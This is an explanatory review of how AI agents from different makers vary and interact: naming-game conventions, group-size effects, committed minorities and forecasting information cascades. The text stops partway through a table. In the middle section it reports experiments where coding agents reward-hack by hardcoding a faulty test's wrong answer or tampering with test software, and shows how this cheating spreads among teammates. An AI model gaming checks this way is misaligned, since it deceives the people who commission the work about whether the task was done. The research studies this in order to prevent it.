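# Behavioural variance and predictability when AI agents from different makers interact

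## What varies when AI agents from different makers meet

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues) that has been given tools, memory and a goal, so it can do things like send messages, buy goods, edit a shared codebase or post on a social network. Several companies make the underlying models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and many more firms and private users build agents on them. These agents increasingly interact with one another. In a same-model population, all the agents run on one model, while in a mixed population they run on different models, usually from different makers.

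AI agents can affect each other even when they have different owners and do not communicate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service with a cap on how many requests it will answer. Each assistant can send as many requests as possible for its own user or hold back to keep the service fast. If too many send all they can, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous to each other and have no way to agree on a fair share, and they act too fast and too often for their users to approve each request.

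### Where an agent's disposition comes from

An agent's disposition is the probability that it takes each possible action in a given situation, such as a 0.9 probability that an assistant holds back when the service is busy. Dispositions depend partly on the model. Willis and colleagues had three models write strategies for a public goods game, in which players either pay into a pot that grows and is then split equally, or keep their money. Under instructions to favour the group, strategies from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68 percent of the time, those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini 67 percent, and those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 39 percent, averaged over every possible history of the other players' moves.

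Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible without determining it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model prompts, memory and tools. The prompt frames the task and may include a persona, a description of the character the agent should play. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) describes three text games that offered identical choices but told different stories, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a murder. The story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variance in agents' actions than the persona did. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona accounted for about 90 percent of the variance and the model for less than 3. The two results are compatible because the second concerns scores for how strongly an agent displayed its persona, where one would expect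 the persona to dominate. Such percentages depend on what the researchers measured and which factors they chose to vary.

The last source of variation is accumulated context, which is whatever the agent has read, done and written to its memory since it started. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, transplanted either the persona or the memory of a strongly authoritarian agent into twenty others. Both transplants moved the recipients' scores on a battery of personality tests about 60 percent of the way toward the donor's, and memory moved them slightly farther. All twenty cases share one donor and one model, so the 60 percent figure may not hold for others. Still, a maker who tests an agent only on its first day misses some of what will influence its behaviour a month later.

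### Three kinds of variance, and why none of them is unpredictability

Within-agent variance is how much one agent's behaviour differs when the same situation is repeated. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agent ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a configuration's best and worst runs. The differences persisted at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Setting it to 0 should in theory remove chance, but hardware rounding and the way servers batch requests reintroduce some. One agent solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5 percent on every one of five attempts.

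How much agents' behaviour appears to vary depends on the level of detail examined. Across 1,140 recorded runs with six models, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents reliably picked the same tools in the same order but varied in the details they passed to those tools, and that this variation had no significant bearing on success. An agent's choice of tools is therefore easier to predict than its exact words.

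Between-model variance is how much average behaviour differs from one model to another in the same situation, as with the 39 and 68 percent above. Raising the temperature does not produce this kind of variance. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) treats temperature only as decision noise, which makes each choice less certain but gives no agent lasting tendencies of its own.

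Between-run variance is how much the outcome for the whole population differs when the same setup runs again. Alisch and colleagues ran the same world of fifty agents ten times, all on one model, with no task and three social platforms to talk on. Of 37 measures of the resulting society, such as how readily pairs fell silent, 32 were stable across the ten runs. That stability holds within one configuration, but with some other models in the same world, agents formed denser networks and kept more lasting partners.

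Predictability is how well one can forecast an outcome from earlier measurements. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Behaviour can vary widely and still be predictable. If half the assistants on the shared service always hold back and the other half never do, they differ as much as they can, yet anyone who knows the proportions can calculate the load in advance.

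The reverse case, in which agents share a model but their collective behaviour still varies, is more troublesome. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested populations of agents on thirteen models, using one model per population. The agents recommended songs from a list of 48 that none had met before. When agents chose alone, two random halves of a population gave each song almost the same share of recommendations. When agents could see a running count of earlier recommendations, the results differed widely across eight parallel runs with the same model and songs, because early picks attracted later ones. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, put 22 simulated cars on a ring road, all controlled by the same model with the same instructions, and the traffic broke up into stop-and-go waves.

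Agents that show no variance between identical reruns can still be hard to predict when their input changes slightly. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) describes a deterministic test in which committees of five agents reproduced their deliberations exactly when nothing changed. Yet rewording the opening scenario without changing its meaning could alter the final decision. Reruns with the original wording would not have revealed this.

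### Adding up the variance

For agents that act alone, the first two kinds of variance combine by a simple rule, the law of total variance. Let Y be the behaviour of an agent picked at random and M the model it runs on. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The first term on the right is the average variance within each model, and the second is the variance of the models' averages. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Four models, equally common, break rules at mean rates of 0, 1, 4 and 5 percent, and within each model the rate has a standard deviation of 1 point from one repetition to the next. The overall mean is 2.5. The models' means lie 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 points away from it, and the average of the squares of those distances is 4.25, the between-model variance. The within-model variance is 1² = 1. The total is 5.25, and the model explains 4.25 / 5.25, or 81 percent. (Strictly,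 a model with a mean rate of 0 could not vary at all, since no rate falls below zero. Correcting for that would lift the share to 85 percent.)

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, did an actual calculation of this type for coding agents. The model's share was, by coincidence, also 81 percent, while the scaffold accounted for 14 percent and the particular pairing of the two for 5 percent. These figures concern programming ability, not a disposition to keep rules or cooperate. They are also imprecise, because they cover only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the plausible range for the model's share is 54 to 93 percent. They come from the minority of runs in which each model appeared in at least two scaffolds and each scaffold with at least two models. On the full leaderboard, 93 of 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the model's effect on their results cannot be separated from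 the scaffold's. Mixed populations have the same problem whenever each maker's model runs in that maker's own software, because an apparent difference between models may then be due to the software.

### Why interaction breaks the sum

The invented example gives each model one fixed mean. In a group an agent's mean depends on who else is present, so the account needs more terms:

behaviour = overall mean + effect of the model + effect of the partners + interaction of model and partners + noise

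The interaction term is the variance that remains because different models respond differently to the same partners. To extend the invented example, suppose the four models are observed half the time alone and half the time among partners who openly break rules. Only the second model responds to these partners, and its rate rises from 1 to 9 percent while the others stay at 0, 4 and 5 percent.

| Source of variance | Agents alone | Alone and among rule-breakers |
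|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.25 (81%) | 4.25 (46%) |
| Partners | none | 1.00 (11%) |
| Interaction of model and partners | none | 3.00 (32%) |
| Repetition within a model | 1.00 (19%) | 1.00 (11%) |
| Total | 5.25 | 9.25 |

The model's contribution happens to be the same in both columns, but its share of the total drops from 81 to 46 percent. Testing the agents alone would not have revealed the 3.00, or that the second-safest model becomes the least safe when it interacts with unsafe agents.

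Real agents show interaction effects, in which the same change in partners affects different models differently. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a game in which six players each hold 40 units and contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everything they kept. For four of five models, the type of scripted partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in the model's contributions. When partners gave the maximum instead of nothing, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution rose from about 8 units to 15, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B fell from about 30 to 20.

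Replacing a single agent could also change the result for the whole group. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, replaced one of them, the groups reached it in 11 of 30 games. Averaging the two models' separate contributions would do little to predict this drop, because the target is a threshold and the all-Gemini groups contributed just enough to reach it.

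Interaction can dampen differences as well as amplify them. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) reworded a persona without changing the strategy it described, then had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The rewording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 27 percentage points on average against fixed opponents, and by 75 points when two copies of GPT-5.2 with the same persona played each other. For DeepSeek's model, the effect was about 9 points smaller with a live partner than against fixed opponents.

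Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, draw the general conclusion that groups of agents must be studied as groups. They borrow from an old dispute in psychology over whether conduct comes from the person or from the situation, which interactionists answer by studying the two together. An agent brings tendencies from its training, which stay fixed while it is in use, and adapts to whatever enters its context. In a group, much of what enters is the output of other agents. Ferrarotti and colleagues write this as a loop:

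hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1)), with (d₁(t+1), …, dₙ(t+1)) = φₜ(h₁(t), …, hₙ(t))

Here hᵢ is the internal state of agent i, eᵢ is what it observes of its surroundings, and dᵢ is what it receives from the other agents, which depends on all of their states through φ. When an agent is tested alone, the tester sets dᵢ directly, which removes the feedback between agents.

The argument establishes that single-agent tests can miss something, but not how much. Where the interaction term is small, adding up individual results may be enough. Observing only the group is also insufficient. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports simulated groups whose overall cooperation partly resembled that of human groups, although the individual agents followed different rules from humans in responding to their neighbours. Two populations whose overall behaviour matches may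 therefore diverge as soon as conditions change.

### Conventions, norms and preparation

Some regularities exist only between agents. A convention is a shared choice that each agent follows because the others do, such as a common date format, so an agent that breaks one mostly inconveniences itself. A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect of one another, such as taking no more than a fair share of the shared service, and an agent may gain by breaking it. Normative drift is a change in an agent's conduct caused by the conduct of the agents around it, as when a restrained assistant starts taking more than its fair share after seeing others do so.

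Correlated choice occurs when similar agents choose the same thing at the same moment because they are similar. For example, a thousand copies of one assistant might all retry a failed request in the same second. This looks like coordination but requires no contact between the agents. Mean-field theory is one way to calculate such group behaviour. It treats each agent as responding to the average state of the others instead of to each of them separately.

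Makers and hosts can also try to shape agents before they meet. Cross-play checks the result of training by testing agents with partners they were not trained with. Onboarding gives an agent instructions, documents or practice before it joins a shared environment, from a one-page list of house rules to a rehearsal with other agents.

The evidence differs mainly in what the researchers hold fixed. Laboratory experiments hold nearly everything fixed and change one thing, so they best support claims about cause but least resemble a marketplace. Theorists assume a fixed rule for how each agent responds, then test the resulting forecast on a real group. Games fix the possible moves and the payoffs while the partners change. Longer simulations, up to towns that run for fifteen days, fix only the starting point and the rules of the world. Events then unfold differently each time, so a single run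 provides little evidence about the next. Trials add real tasks and sometimes real money, but the experimenter still decides who takes part. Studies of preparation must compare the same population in the same surroundings with and without the training or onboarding, or they cannot attribute the difference to it.

Observers of open networks control none of this and often do not know which models they are watching. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes a keyword search through the self-introductions of 10,465 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The search yielded a label for 35 percent of the agents. The most common label, OpenClaw, is a software wrapper that can run any model, so the model family is known for about one agent in eight.

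## Laboratory experiments on how norms form and spread

Most laboratory work on how conventions form uses the naming game, in which the members of a group come to share a name for something without anyone in charge. Researchers analysed the game mathematically and ran it with human volunteers before trying it on language models.

### The naming game step by step

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play the game. The software picks two agents at random. Each chooses a name from a list of ten single letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent then learns what the other chose and stores the result in a memory that holds only its last five meetings. The software then repeats the process with another random pair.

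No agent knows it belongs to a group. Each is told to collect as many points as it can in a game with one co-player, so it has a reason to match whoever it meets but not to consider the other 22. The software shuffles the list of letters for each agent at every meeting, which stops agents from agreeing simply by taking the first letter.

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, with one model per group. Groups on all four models still formed a convention, settling on a single letter. With three of the models, this took no more than about 15 rounds, and each agent averaged one or two meetings per round. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as fast.

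Barrie and Törnberg objected that models may have read about earlier naming games and be reproducing the known outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), that they had set out to study how these populations behave in an established experiment, not to test whether conventions arise under any conditions. This answer does not rule out that memorisation could explain why a group agrees. But memorisation could hardly explain which letter wins, because the standard theory gives every letter the same chance, while the groups favoured some letters, and the favourites differed between models.

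A later replication showed that the set-up itself can easily produce agreement. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on twelve small models that anyone can download, and ten formed conventions. On five of them, agents matched in all of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list, because they all saw the list in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, groups on those five models still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50 or fewer. Irrelevant details also changed the results. Microsoft's Phi-3 formed a convention in 90 percent of runs when the persona was written as a sentence, but in none when it was laid out as a table.

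### How unbiased agents make a biased group

In experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, groups of agents that could choose from the whole alphabet always settled on A, which single agents already strongly preferred. With ten letters that did not include A, agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no measurable preference in their first choice. If the ten letters were equally good, each should have become the convention about a tenth of the time, but some did so much more often than others.

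A simpler game with only two letters, Q and M, shows where the bias comes from. At the first meeting, agents on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with a fair coin. At the second meeting, agents that had just matched kept their letter 99.4 percent of the time, and those that had failed to match switched 97.3 percent of the time. This rule treats both letters alike, so the overall split was still about even.

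The asymmetry appeared at the third meeting, among agents that had failed twice. Agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. This raised M's share of all third choices to 56 percent. Agents then met M more often, so they matched on it and kept it more often, and its lead grew until it became the convention.

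A tester who looked only at first choices would have called this model neutral. Its bias lies in how it responds to a particular mixture of successes and failures, which agents acquire only by interacting with each other. A tester can still measure this bias in a single agent by giving it invented histories.

### Group size

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded the probability that a model picks each of two words, given each possible memory of up to five meetings. There are 1,365 such memories, counting the empty one. They could then simulate very large groups by drawing choices from these probabilities, without running the model at every meeting, and the simulations agreed closely with groups of live agents. They tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) on eleven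 pairs of words, many of them socially charged, such as "man" and "woman".

In groups of 24, interaction could amplify single agents' preferences, create a preference where they had none, or reverse the preference they had. Given "American" and "Mexican", groups ended on "Mexican" more reliably than single agents chose it. Given "White" and "African", single agents were neutral but groups favoured "African". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

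The minimal naming game, the standard mathematical version of the game, produces only amplification. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the speaker in this version draws a word at random from its own list. If the hearer already has the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it. Unlike language models, agents following this rule cannot treat a mixed history differently from its mirror image.

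Flint and colleagues then varied the number of agents. The table below shows the results for GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African". The second column, calculated here for comparison, gives the typical distance from an even split (0.5/√N) when N agents each make a first choice by tossing a fair coin.

| Agents in the group | Luck in the first choices | Runs that ended on "African" | Between-run variance |
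|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±29 points | 59.9% | 0.240 |
| 10 | ±16 points | 72.0% | 0.202 |
| 100 | ±5 points | 98.1% | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | ±1.6 points | 100% | 0.000 |

Larger groups are more predictable here because the effect of luck shrinks as the group grows, while the bias does not. In a group of three, one or two lucky matches can fill everyone's memory with the same word within a few rounds, before a slight bias toward the other word has had time to matter. In a group of a thousand, a lucky streak can reach only a small part of the group, while the bias applies at every meeting.

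The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with the words "short" and "tall", to around ten thousand, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". So no fixed number of agents counts as "large", and a test with 24 agents may be above or below the threshold.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with a mean-field theory. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, where a state is one of the 1,365 possible histories. Then

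dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

An agent in state i meets an agent in state j at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent is in state k after the meeting. The double sum therefore represents the agents entering state k, and −xₖ represents those leaving it. The equation is deterministic, so the starting shares determine all later shares.

The equation has two resting points that matter, one where every memory contains only the first word and one where every memory contains only the second. For most combinations of model and words, one or both are stable. Where both are stable, the outcome depends on the starting point. All the agents start with empty memories, so large groups always end at the same resting point. The theory also covers some failures to agree. For Llama and the words "less" and "more", neither resting point is stable, and large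 groups stayed mixed indefinitely.

These results need two qualifications before they are applied to real populations. First, any agent could meet any other, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which reuses the same stored probabilities, finds that who is connected to whom also matters. Second, a larger population reduces the role of luck only when agents stop seeing early choices. In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, agents saw a running count of all earlier picks, and the first few picks kept attracting others.

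Every group ran on a single model, which matters more for populations from several makers. Given the words "her" and "his", groups on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents on all four models had nearly the same preferences. It is unknown what a group made of all four would do. One could extend the equation by giving each model its own Pₖ, and the probabilities needed for this are already stored.

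### Committed minorities

A group of language-model agents normally keeps a convention once it has agreed on one. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by starting groups in full agreement on one of two letters, then adding agents that always played the other letter. In an earlier experiment with humans, a committed minority like this overturned the convention once it reached about 25 percent of the group.

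Among language models, the share of committed agents needed to change a group's letter ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent with Llama 2. The Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, which may have made them easier to sway. Groups that started with the letter they would have favoured anyway resisted far more committed agents than groups that started with the other letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the disfavoured letter abandoned it even without committed agents.

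Bin Tareaf also found no common threshold among smaller models. With two models, groups abandoned the established convention when 20 percent of agents were committed to an alternative. With five others, this took 30 percent or more, so none matched the human range of 21 to 25 percent. With another two, the convention survived even when 40 percent of the group opposed it.

This matters for mixed populations because an agent from another maker can be committed without being an attacker, for example if its training or instructions make it always write dates in one format. Whether it changed the convention would depend mostly on the model the majority ran on.

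### From labels to conduct

A group's choice to say M instead of Q harms nobody, but an agent that cheats may gain while the person who commissioned the work loses. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how this kind of cheating spreads among coding agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed their designs and predictions in advance.

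Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. The software marked each submission in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

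Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and not to the presence of teammates. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given it. After the first round, agents' behaviour did depend on their teammates. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments with somewhat different problems, so small differences between them mean little.

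| What the agent saw in the record or chat | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

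Rejecting cheats only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then read the rejected code also cheated. When the automatic check rejected the cheat, most agents still copied it.

Vaid considers two explanations. The first is permission, meaning that agents take the word "accepted" as a sign that cheating is tolerated. Agents often gave this reason in their written reasoning, and it fits the effect of the audit line. The second is method, meaning that agents copy the cheating code in the record because it passes and every honest attempt fails. This better explains why agents copied rejected cheats. It also fits a test in which Vaid removed the labels from the record but kept the sentence about acceptance, and copying fell only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents. Both explanations seem to be partly right, so a host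 who corrects the label removes the permission but leaves the working code visible. Vaid did not test deleting rejected cheats from the record.

Warnings worked best when they came early. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. One warning achieved little once the software had accepted the cheat, as the table shows. Placement also mattered, as an honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect.

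Vaid tested whether cheating could spread from a single agent, using twelve networks of 256 agents. In each of five rounds, every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the remaining agents, 11 percent cheated in the round after the first cheat and 30 percent cheated three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12 percent.

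Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. This gap probably overstates the influence of neighbours somewhat, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours, apart from the planted cheater. Seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14 percent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. The other experiments used random assignment, which still gives them an advantage over reports of real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents who found a message board full of exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly cheating spread there.

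How long the drift lasts depends on how much of its earlier context the agent keeps. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. None of these experiments change the model, so a host can probably undo most of the effect by clearing the agent's context.

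### Which experiments mix makers

Vaid's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round it plays, and about 80 percent of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Only the last three experiments tested other models: four from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and two small open models. No live team combined agents from different makers. When the record showed one accepted cheat by a teammate, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent with Luna, from 9 to 86 percent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The models therefore differ partly in how they respond to others, which is the interaction term of the variance formula.

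*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) did test whether cheating spreads between models from different makers, though only in one direction. The researchers trained small open models from Alibaba and Google until these cheated habitually, then gave their code to agents running on other models as reference material. Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models often copied the cheat, and GPT-5.5 almost never did. This is nearly the opposite of Vaid's ranking, in which the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model refused. However, the two studies used different model versions and different cheats. The cheats in Hu's study involved planting files and commands that interfere with the testing software, which is harder to imitate than returning an expected answer. Hu and colleagues also point out that a model may fail to copy a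 cheat because it is unable to. An agent's maker is evidently a poor guide to whether it will pick up bad conduct.

Models also differ in how readily they form conventions. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) placed four agents in a simulated Korean online community and gave them something new to talk about, without asking them to invent a word for it. Afterwards, each agent reported separately whether a name had emerged. Groups of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents or four Gemini 3 Flash agents always produced a shared name, while groups of four GPT-4o agents did so in a fifth of cases. Results from groups running one maker's model may therefore not hold for populations that include other makers' models.

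*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of humans and pairs of AI agents developed shared ways of describing things, but human-AI pairs did not, even after the researchers prompted the AI to write more like a person. One suggested reason is that two copies of a model interpret words the same way from the start. Pairs of models from different makers presumably fall somewhere between same-model pairs and human-AI pairs, but the experiment did not test them.

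### Conventions shown, norms mostly not

The naming game demonstrates conventions. An agent that breaks one loses points because it fails to match, and nobody disapproves. Whether agents also form norms, in the sense of standards that members expect of one another and may enforce, is a separate matter. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, offer a way to decide without guessing at what goes on inside a model. They require three things:

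- There must be a regularity, so that behaviour in the group becomes more alike.
- Members must maintain it by affecting something that the others act as if they care about. Animals that all drink at the only water hole share a habit, but none of them enforces it.
- Other groups in similar conditions must be able to settle on something else.

This definition is broader than the usual one. Anagnou and Salge count the shared letter as a norm because agents can make each other lose points by failing to match. They add that the experimenters supplied those points, so the game does not show what agents would enforce without them. The result also does not hold for groups above the critical size found by Flint and colleagues, because every run in those groups ends on the same word, so the third condition fails.

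By the same test, the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments is normative drift and not yet a norm. Agents changed their behaviour after seeing what teammates did and what the software accepted. But no teammate rewarded a cheat or penalised an honest submission, and the label "cheat" came from an automated check.

There is some evidence that models respond to being watched. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which a model votes in a simulated meeting after its peers have argued for the other side. Five of six models voted with their peers more often when, in the scenario, others could react to their vote, for instance because the ballot carried their name or counted toward a performance review. The peers were only text in a prompt and could not react. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) had groups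 of agents deliberate about how to distribute income. The groups favoured the same principle as human groups, to maximise total income while guaranteeing a minimum, and agreed on it more uniformly than humans did. This does not show that the agents would hold one another to it, and Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then go on breaking it.

Experiments with real sanctions have given mixed results. Bin Tareaf let groups of four agents contribute to a common pool and, in some runs, pay to take points away from each other. This option raises contributions among humans, but among the agents it lowered them on four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, and contributions fell most on the models that punished most. Without punishment, contributions on most models rose or held steady, so fear of sanctions was not what sustained cooperation in those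 runs. In another experiment that Anagnou and Salge summarise, agents came to punish cheats and also those who let cheats go unpunished. But when the experimenters made the agents bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with nearly all the agents cheating and the punishers under attack.

Agents can also object to cheating without being able to punish it. In a group of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, 14 percent cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reported that about 24 percent warned others, filed complaints or refused to take part, but they had no enforcement tools and the cheating continued.

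## Predicting a population from measurements of single agents

Researchers can sometimes forecast how a population of agents will behave without running it. They give one agent the same decision many times, in each situation it might face in the group, and record how often it chooses each option. They feed these probabilities into a theory or a lightweight simulation that replaces the language model. To check the forecast, they compare it with a full run, in which the model makes every decision. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* used this method for the naming game, where any agent could meet any other. On most real networks, each agent sees only its own contacts, and some agents have many more contacts than others.

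### How one agent responds to its contacts

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied information cascades in networks of 1,000 agents. In a cascade, a post spreads because agents share what their contacts have shared. At the start, a randomly chosen fraction of agents, called seeds, share the post. In each later round, if more of an agent's contacts have shared since its last decision, the agent decides whether to share. An agent that declines may decide again later, but one that has shared cannot undo it. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers.

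Each decision is a separate query to mistral:7b, a small open model. The prompt describes a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, and it contains the post, the number of followed accounts that support it, and a yes-or-no question. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds. Baumann and Starnini used four one-sentence political posts: that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

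They measured

f(m, k) = the probability that an agent shares in a single decision when m of its k contacts have shared

They made 200 queries for each combination of post, m and k, which keeps the standard error of each estimate to 3.5 percentage points or less. The best-connected agent in any of their networks had 155 contacts, so they measured up to k = 155, which required about two million queries per post.

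Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. When 20 percent of their contacts had shared a post, agents with 10 contacts shared it at most 1 percent of the time, while agents with 100 contacts shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 6 or 7 of them had done so, while agents with 152 contacts needed roughly 12 to 18. Classic theories of contagion, which assume that people respond either to a fixed fraction or to a fixed number, do not describe these agents' behaviour.

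Sharing rates differed most between posts when agents had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time if it was the gun post, 23 percent if it was the police post, 20 percent if it was the "limited" post and 2 percent if it was the "stopped" post.

### From the response to the cascade

An agent whose contacts share one after another gets several chances to share. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

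F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.1 after its first contact shares, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The probability that it shares at one of these three points is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.75.

Baumann and Starnini turned this into a forecast in two ways. One was a simulation that replaced each query with a random draw from the measured probabilities. The other was a mean-field theory for networks. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

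q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ qₖ A(k, q)

Here ρ₀ is the fraction of seeds, and qₖ is the probability that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of that agent's other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. Since q appears on both sides, one starts from q = 0 and repeatedly substitutes the value of the right-hand side for q until it stops changing. With few seeds, q often settles at a low value. Adding slightly more seeds can cross a tipping point, where q no longer settles at that low value and instead climbs until most of the network has shared.

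Both forecasts came close to the full runs, including their tipping points. In the full runs, the police post spread slightly earlier than forecast, and "limited" did too, by a smaller margin. Baumann and Starnini note that this agreement is to be expected, because their agents respond only to the post, m and k, and the measurement records all three. Their results were more informative when they left something out.

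### Forecasts that ignore the number of contacts

They first averaged the measured responses over all numbers of contacts, leaving a single curve that depends only on the fraction of contacts that have shared. They also tried giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. This imitates earlier work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, who measured agents in groups where everyone saw everyone else. One can apply this response by matching either the fraction or the number of contacts that have shared.

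The table shows results for networks in which most agents have a few contacts and a few have very many. Each error is the average difference, in percentage points, between a shortcut's forecast of the final share of agents reached and the forecast from the full response.

| Post | Seeds needed to reach half the network | Error, averaged response | Error, 155-contact response by fraction | Error, 155-contact response by number |
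|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration limited | 6.1% | 19 | 19 | 65 |
| Migration stopped | 13.3% | 36 | 40 | 44 |
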